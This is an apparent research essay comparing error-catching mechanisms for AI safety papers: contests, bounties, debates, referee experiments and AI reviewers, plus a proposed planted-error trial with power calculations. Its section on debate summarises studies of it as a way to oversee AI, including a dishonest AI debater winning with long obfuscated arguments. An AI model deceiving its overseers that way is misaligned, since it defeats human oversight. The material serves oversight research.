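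Across the three contests, the best-documented plain error is therefore the small one in GiveWell's water calculation. Entrants may have reported more errors in losing entries, but contests seldom publish which claims the judges confirmed. The criticism contest also paid an average of only about $350 per entry, while rebuilding a complex model can take weeks. Entrants who do that much work have a strong reason to present their findings as a major flaw.

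### Bounties pay for confirmed errors

The organiser of a bounty only has to decide whether a reported error is real and, if the rates vary, how serious it is, not which criticism is most interesting. The ERROR programme combines a bounty with a commissioned review. According to The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific ERRORs* (2024), it pays investigators a base fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs even if they find no errors, and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs if they do. The programme has 250,000 francs to examine 100 papers over four years, starting with highly cited psychology papers, and may expand into AI.

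The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported that ERROR posted its first completed review on 17 May 2024, with 12 others under way. The review examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, and the journal's editor saw no need for a correction. In January 2025, ERROR (2025) announced that Will Lowe had found a major error affecting a core conclusion of a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues, which linked police killings to regional racial bias. The programme recommended that the authors seek a correction. One of them publicly welcomed the process and discussed the finding.

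By October 2024, ERROR had obtained authors' agreement to take part for only 17 of 134 selected papers, about 13%, The Publication Plan reported. Some authors no longer had the data, and others cited legal reasons for not sharing theirs. Authors who keep good records and trust their results are probably more willing to take part, so the reviewed papers may contain fewer errors than the ones ERROR could not examine. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, because they need the right technical skills and no conflict of interest, and junior researchers may hesitate to criticise senior ones.

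ERROR's published rates make it possible to work out a cost per serious error. If the reviewer gets the full fee, a paper without errors costs 1,500 francs, including 500 for its authors. A paper with the worst kind of error costs 3,750, because the reviewer earns the top bonus and the authors lose half their payment. Suppose one paper in ten has such an error and the others have none:

9 × 1,500 + 3,750 = 17,250 francs per serious error

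If reviewers missed half of these errors, the programme would have to review 20 papers to catch one, which would cost 32,250 francs. These sums exclude pay for the staff who recruit authors and judge the reports, and the one-in-ten error rate is invented. ERROR plans its own cost-benefit analysis, which will also have to estimate what ERROR calls counterfactual costs, such as the harm done by errors that stay in the literature.

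A pure bounty pays only the investigators who find an error. Its cost per error caught looks low because the others work for free, and they may stop taking part. An unclaimed bounty, like an empty comment thread, is also hard to interpret without a record of who searched and for how long.

### Why a bounty must price severity

A flat rate per error pays investigators most for finding small errors. If each error earns 100 francs, an investigator who spots ten wrong cross-references in an hour earns 1,000, while one who spends three days rerunning the code and finds that the main result is false earns 100. The programme would have a very low cost per error but miss most of the errors that matter.

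Arslan, a co-founder of ERROR, avoids this in a personal bounty on his own papers by varying the reward. He offers a beer for a typo or an omitted citation and €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement. Anyone who reports a bug gets paid within two months or receives an argument for why it was not a bug. Arslan therefore judges criticism of his own work, as the AI Futures Project did when it paid $500 for titotal's critique of its forecast. At ERROR, the organization's own staff make the decision, which gives authors less chance to argue that a serious error is minor.

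Software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Google raised its highest rewards by up to 200% in 2024, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that it then received more high-value bugs. This supports paying more for reports of more serious errors, but a security flaw is easier to confirm than an error in a research argument, because the finder can often demonstrate an attack. Software also has an established community of professional bug hunters who can respond to higher rewards, while AI safety has no comparable group of people who make a living by checking papers.

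AI checkers strengthen the case for paying little for easy finds. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in research that evaluates public policies. The first reasoning models caught about 30% of errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July one model caught 99% in a test with single errors. The lowest cost of catching half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. A flat bounty would therefore attract thousands of machine-generated reports that the organiser could have produced for much less. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, so the 99% catch rate alone does not show how many false reports an organiser would have to sort through.

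### Debates between people who disagree about AI risk

In a debate, the other side can reply at once, whereas an author criticised in a contest or for a bounty may never answer. Immediate replies should expose weak objections as well as weak arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, organised the most thorough attempt at such a debate on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

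The institute recruited 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree rather than compete to persuade a judge.

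| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Both groups moved their forecasts slightly towards each other's, but many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the median sceptic gave very bad outcomes from AI a 30% chance and the median concerned participant gave them 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such outcomes might happen. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the participants mostly understood each other's arguments but still disagreed because of deeper differences in how they saw the world.

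The earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had a similar result. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments about several threats to humanity. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Open Philanthropy later awarded the institute $75,000 for the tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

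The debates may have caught many errors even though the estimates moved little. Suppose a sceptic shows that a concerned participant has counted one risk twice, which should lower the participant's estimate from 25% to 20%. If the participant then accepts a different argument that raises it back to 25%, the debate has caught an error but the estimate ends where it started. People can also change their estimates because an opponent is charming or has tired them out, even if nobody found an error. And if both sides reason correctly from different assumptions about how fast the world changes, there may be no error to find. To count the errors caught, somebody would have to go through the discussions and list each mistake that a participant pointed out and the person who made it accepted.

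### Experiments with a judge

Other researchers have studied debate on questions with known answers, mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions about long stories. A judge who could not read the story chose between two answers. In the debates, two people who had read it each defended a different answer and could quote passages as evidence. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

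Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation with one adviser. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. If judges either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 68% of the debates and 48% of the consultations. The debates were also about a third shorter. The honest debater's mistakes explained 46% of the judges' errors after debates, so that debater's skill matters as much as the format.

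Results with AI debaters depend on the task. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate similar reading questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without access to the story or the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and tested more subjects, including mathematics and coding, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy when the adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave no consistent advantage over the judge answering alone.

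Letting the two sides respond to each other also seems to matter. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), readers were given one written argument for each of two answers, and neither side could respond. The arguments did not help readers answer the questions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims closer to real controversies. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. Accuracy was about 10% higher with debate. The improvement was larger for people who began with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics, so a debate's apparent success depends partly on who judges it.

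### Errors that a debate can hide

Debate works best when a false claim rests on one step that the opponent can identify. In OpenAI experiments described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), a dishonest debater could give a long argument for a false conclusion without either side being able to locate the mistake. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Yet an opponent who challenges any one step will probably lose that exchange. Long conceptual arguments about AI risk could fail in the same way.

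*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a remedy in which one AI system breaks a claim into smaller ones and its opponent gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The paper proves that honest debaters can succeed this way, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The proof concerns idealised AI debaters, and people reviewing a safety paper would find the procedure hard to follow by hand.

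Even where debate clearly helps, a judge's accuracy does not measure the catch rate, because the judge may choose the right answer without noticing any particular mistake. A debater may also expose several errors and still lose to a more persuasive opponent. An experimenter could measure the catch rate separately by asking people to debate the soundness of a paper with planted errors, then counting the errors they mention, whatever the verdict. This count would include errors that the judge ignored, and would show how often both sides missed the same one.

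## Comparing mechanisms on the same papers

The share of planted errors that commenters catch in debate would be hard to compare with the share caught by referees who had read different papers. Suppose commenters catch 40% of the errors in one set of papers and referees catch 25% in another. The referees may be worse at finding errors, or their papers may have had longer proofs and subtler mistakes. If both groups read the same versions of the same papers, differences between papers can't explain the gap. Using the same papers also shows which of the errors found by commenters would have got past these referees. Counts of public corrections don't show this.

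Nobody appears to have compared forum comments, paid reviews, bounties and referees on the same AI safety papers. The closest studies come from medicine, machine-learning conferences and tests of AI reviewers.

### Junior reviewers with a checklist

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of reviewing 119 reports of randomised medical trials. They obtained the manuscripts as first submitted to 24 journals, along with first-round reviews from an average of 2.5 referees per paper. They then recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never refereed a trial. After online training, each was asked to spend no more than 30 minutes checking one manuscript with COBPeer, an online checklist.

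Eight of the checklist's nine items cover whether the report includes essential information, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. The ninth is whether the main outcome differs from the one the researchers registered in advance. Pairs of experts in reviewing medical evidence judged the same items, without seeing either group's verdicts, to establish the right answers.

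Medical researchers call the catch rate sensitivity. They also report specificity, the share of sound items that a reviewer correctly leaves alone.

| | Early-career researchers with COBPeer | Usual referees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, missing information | 86% | 20% |
| Specificity, missing information | 61% | 77% |
| Sensitivity, changed main outcome | 61% | 11% |
| Specificity, changed main outcome | 77% | 98% |
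| Real problems flagged, all items | 352 of 421 | 80 of 421 |
| False alarms, all items | 241 of 650 | 131 of 650 |

The early-career researchers found about 2.3 more real problems per paper than the referees and raised about 0.9 more false alarms. Their precision was therefore higher, at 59% compared with 38%, though their specificity was lower. The referees flagged 19% of the items that had a problem and 20% of those that did not, so their complaints did not predict which items the experts would find inadequate. This may be because the experts counted information as missing only if its absence would obstruct a later review of the evidence, while referees may have wanted other details.

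The number of false alarms varied widely by topic. On harms, the early-career researchers flagged 113 of the 119 papers, including 44 of the 48 that the experts considered adequate. Flagging every paper would have done almost as well. On trial registration, which is easy to check, they found 16 of 18 problems and raised only five false alarms. The experts later rechecked all 372 false alarms from both groups and changed their verdict on eight, so careless expert judgements explain few of the false alarms.

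The study tests the checklist at least as much as the people. The early-career researchers had one task, training and a list of what to look for, while the referees had to assess the whole paper and nobody had asked them to check these nine items. The results therefore do not show that beginners make better referees. The study also covers only papers that journals eventually published, so it leaves out any problems that led referees to reject a paper.

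### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS has twice run an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. In 2014, the conference's chairs randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and split the reviewers into two independent groups. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
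|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Second committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random at the conference's usual acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 36%. The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and a rerun would again have changed about half of the accepted list.

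Much of the inconsistency comes from differences in taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled about 6,000 review scores from 2014 and estimated that, after adjusting for each reviewer's harshness, half of the remaining variation reflected opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. When two committees reach different decisions, we can't tell from the decisions alone whether only one of them noticed a broken proof or whether they disagree about how interesting the topic is.

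Agreement between committees is no better as a measure of correctness. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree with each other and still choose badly. Committees can also agree because they miss the same errors. Suppose every paper has one fatal flaw, each committee independently has a 30% chance of noticing it, and a committee accepts any paper in which it finds no flaw. Both committees miss the flaw in 49% of papers and both catch it in 9%, so they agree on 58% of papers but are both wrong in more than four-fifths of those cases.

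The experiments could still provide evidence about errors if somebody reread the written reviews. For each paper, an expert could list the mistakes that either committee reported, check which were real, and count how many of those both committees had reported. The committees worked separately, so their reports would suit capture-recapture, but the resulting catch rate would apply only to refereeing.

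### People and AI reading the same papers

Several projects in 2026 compared individual criticisms instead of decisions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reported the largest expert assessment. Kim, Yoon and colleagues took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which the human reviews and an earlier manuscript were public. Three AI models reviewed the manuscripts, with a limit of five criticisms each. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 human and AI criticisms was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and well supported.

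| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were fully useful. Newer models have since replaced all three AI reviewers. The percentages are similar to precision and don't measure the catch rate. Many of the criticisms were judgements about what the authors should have done and didn't identify errors. The scientists could probably tell which criticisms came from a machine, because the AI reviews had a distinctive format of a claim followed by quoted evidence.

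About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the reviews by up to three humans. The scientists judged 82% of these unmatched criticisms to be correct, though the correct ones tended to be less important. A single AI reviewer reproduced 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as a second human reviewer (26%).

Using several AI models adds less variety than using several human reviewers. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI lists were shorter, averaging about four points while the human lists averaged about nine. If two lists match perfectly, lists of four have 4 matching pairs out of 16, or 25%, while lists of nine have 9 out of 81, or 11%. After adjusting for list length, the AI reviewers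 overlapped roughly three times as much as the humans, instead of seven times.

People and AI also concentrate on different parts of a paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the official reviews of 70 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with the combined comments of three AI systems. On average, humans and AI systems both flagged 7 paragraphs per paper, humans alone flagged another 9, and the AI systems alone flagged another 15. Humans wrote 39% of the comments overall but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about mathematics, experiments and notation. Two reviewers can flag the same paragraph for different reasons, so the number of shared paragraphs overstates how often humans and AI found the same problem. No one checked whether the comments that only the AI systems made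 were right.

Other studies measure how many of the human reviewers' points an AI reviewer reproduces, and their results differ greatly. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) ran ten AI reviewers on 20 computer-architecture submissions from the authors' own files. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared AI and human reviews at several venues. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined changes to instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a software project.

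| Material | AI review | Human points reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-architecture submissions | Ten reviewers, about 94 comments per paper | 85% |
| ICLR papers | One GPT review | 52% |
| *Nature Communications* papers | One GPT review | 33% |
| *Nature*-family papers | Three reviewers, up to five points each | 46% |
| Agent instruction files | One reviewer, three systems tested | 1–4% |

The number of comments explains part of the spread. In the study of ICLR and *Nature Communications*, GPT raised a median of 36 concerns per review and humans raised 11. Once the researchers controlled for length, GPT did about as well as another human. Wu found that four AI reviewers reproduced 72% of human points and ten reproduced 85%, while comments that matched no human point rose from 9 to 29 per paper.

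The definition of a match matters at least as much, because a lenient rule and a strict one could produce very different figures from the same two reviews. Wu counted a comment as a match if it approached the same issue from a related angle, and the model that wrote the reviews also judged the matches. The study of instruction files required a match to raise the same concern in the same direction, supported by an exact quotation.

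The most encouraging result in Wu's study is that the AI reviewers reproduced 139 of the 145 points that human reviewers had considered major. But Wu treats the human reviews as the right answers, so if an AI reviewer caught a false theorem that every human had missed, the catch would count as a false alarm. This method measures how well AI can stand in for those reviewers, but not whether it catches errors they missed, which is what makes a second mechanism worth having.

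Opinion surveys have the opposite problem, because they include such catches without verifying them. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave all 22,977 papers in its 2026 main review process an AI review as well as human ones. According to the Alignment Journal's summary of the survey that followed, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. Among reviewers, 47% said the AI had caught concerns that humans would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed things that humans would catch.

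### A trial for AI safety research

A trial that compared informal review with refereeing would need known errors, equal effort and judges who do not know where a report came from. It could work as follows:

1. Authors of safety papers provide unpublished drafts and agree to keep them offline until the reviews are finished.
2. An expert who will not review the draft plants about ten errors of different kinds and severities. The authors confirm that each one is wrong by their own standard.
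3. The organisers randomly assign each draft to a closed forum, paid reviewers, a bounty or conference-style referees.
4. Every group receives the same files, the same request for a complete list of errors and the same total reviewing time, such as ten hours per draft.
5. An editor splits the reports into single claims, each with a location and a reason, and removes names, formatting and any sign of the mechanism.
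6. Two experts independently judge whether each claim is right and whether correcting the error would change the paper's main conclusion. A third settles disagreements.

The authors' confirmation in step 2 matters because attempts to plant errors don't always produce clear ones. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues checked 40 of the errors that an AI model had planted for their benchmark, and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five ambiguous.

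The drafts will also contain an unknown number of natural errors, so the organisers could compare only how many confirmed natural errors each mechanism finds per draft. If paid reviewers find more planted errors than the forum but fewer natural ones, the planted errors are probably poor imitations of natural ones.

Sending separate copies of each draft to all four mechanisms would be better than assigning each draft to only one. The organisers could then see which natural errors only one mechanism found, and they would need a quarter as many drafts for the same total reviewing time. Finding four separate sets of qualified people for each draft would be difficult, however. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for one of MIRI's papers.

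Severity will be the hardest thing to judge. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, pairs of scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but because they called most criticisms correct, chance alone would have produced about 80%. They agreed only 60% of the time when rating significance on a three-level scale. Judges might agree more often on the narrower question of whether the main conclusion still holds, especially if the authors write down that conclusion before the trial starts.

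### How many errors the trial needs

Suppose referees catch 30% of the planted errors and paid reviewers catch 45%. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. If every error were independent, each mechanism would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160 errors

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. But errors in the same draft are not independent, because a careful reviewer will catch many of them while a hurried one will miss most. The intra-paper correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are for errors in one draft. With m errors per draft, the required number of errors grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With ten errors per draft and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises the total to about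 300 errors, or 30 drafts, per mechanism.

The *British Medical Journal* trial suggests that 0.1 is a reasonable guess for the correlation. If its reviewers had caught each of the nine errors in the first paper independently at the average rate, the variance of their scores would have been about 1.8. It was 3.6, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.12.

Other choices change the size of the trial considerably:

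| Design | Errors per mechanism | Drafts per mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ten errors per draft, correlation 0.1 | 304 | 30 |
| Five errors per draft, correlation 0.1 | 224 | 45 |
| Ten errors per draft, correlation 0.3 | 592 | 59 |
| Ten per draft, correlation 0.1, corrected for all six comparisons among four mechanisms | 468 | 47 |
| Counting only errors that overturn the conclusion, two per draft, correlation 0.1 | 176 | 88 |

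The last row is the most problematic because a trial with 30 drafts per mechanism would include only 60 errors that overturn a conclusion. That is enough to detect a gap of about 26 percentage points between mechanisms, but not one of 15. Planting more of these errors in each draft would help, but a draft with six of them would no longer resemble a real paper.

With four mechanisms and 30 drafts each, the trial needs 120 reviews. The Alignment Journal's plan sets a standard fee of $600 for reviewing a 20-page paper, and at that rate the reviews would cost $72,000. Planting the errors and judging the reports would cost extra. Finding enough people may be harder than finding the money, since the Alignment Journal says its user base is too small to give its own experiments statistical power.

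### Why forum comments are hard to test

The trial needs a closed forum because planted errors in public posts would mislead readers. Authors would publish only the versions without them. Giving every group the same warning about deliberate mistakes keeps the comparison fair, but it may make all the catch rates higher than they would be in ordinary review.

A closed forum also stops commenters from choosing what to read and how thoroughly. In *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019*, only 12% of the comments by outsiders were full review reports. Assigning people to drafts and asking them for complete lists of errors would make commenting close to unpaid refereeing.

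Giving each mechanism equal hours shows which one finds the most errors in a given amount of reading, but a forum's main weakness may be that nobody reads the work. Suppose commenters catch 40% of the errors in a draft they read closely, but only one post in five gets a close reading. The catch rate across all posts would be 8%. To measure this, the organisers could give the forum's members 300 hours for 30 drafts, let them divide the time as they like, and report how many drafts nobody opened. Bounty hunters would also need to log their hours, including those that earned no reward.

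Conceptual errors create a different problem, because the experts may not agree on what counts as one. Some can be planted fairly, such as an argument that changes the meaning of "goal" halfway through, if the paper's authors agree beforehand that the change makes the argument fail. The experts could count objections that are matters of judgement separately for each mechanism, since a funder might value them more than corrected equations. The trial's result would then apply mainly to errors the experts agree on, and the mechanism that is best at finding those could be mediocre at challenging a research agenda.

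AI checkers could also make the four mechanisms harder to compare, because if every reviewer runs the same model on the draft, the mechanisms will report many of the same errors. Banning AI would be hard to enforce and would make the trial less realistic. The Alignment Journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, and a trial could copy this by collecting one list of errors before the AI report and another after it. Reviewers might still use a model privately for the first list, but the difference between the lists would give an estimate of what the supplied report added.

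### Cheaper designs

Some safety papers, such as the NeurIPS paper on power-seeking and the ICLR paper on contrast-consistent search, have had both referees and a forum discussion. A researcher could collect such papers, extract every claimed error from the reviews and the threads, and have experts judge the claims without knowing which source they came from. Referees and forum commenters usually read different versions of a paper, though, so the comparison should include only errors present in both versions. Papers that attract a long thread are also more prominent than most, which would make the forum look better at catching errors than it usually is.

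Atmospheric science offers a precedent. The journal *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* posts manuscripts for invited referees and any interested scientist to discuss in public. Bornmann, Herich and colleagues (*In public peer review of submitted manuscripts, how do reviewer comments differ*, 2012) classified 390 comments on 119 manuscripts. Referees wrote more than volunteers did about presentation, the conclusions and what the field would gain from publication. The researchers concluded that referees' comments helped more in selecting and improving papers. They compared the topics people raised rather than the errors they caught, but someone could reread the same kind of comments and count errors.

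Comparing a preprint with its own refereed version takes even less work. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* did this for biology papers and found that the journal versions reported 4.7 percentage points more of the required information. A similar study of safety papers could count errors in both versions. The difference would include corrections the authors made on their own and exclude errors that referees reported but the authors left in.

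A random audit of forum posts would give the most direct estimate of how well comments catch errors. Experts would draw 100 posts at random, including posts without comments, and list the errors in each post's original version before reading the thread. They would then check how many of these errors commenters had reported. If the experts found 200 errors and commenters had reported 20 of them, the catch rate on those errors would be 10%, plus or minus about four percentage points. At five hours per post, the audit would take 500 hours, and it would not require deceiving anyone. It would miss errors the experts overlooked and corrections readers sent privately, and it would need archived versions of edited posts.
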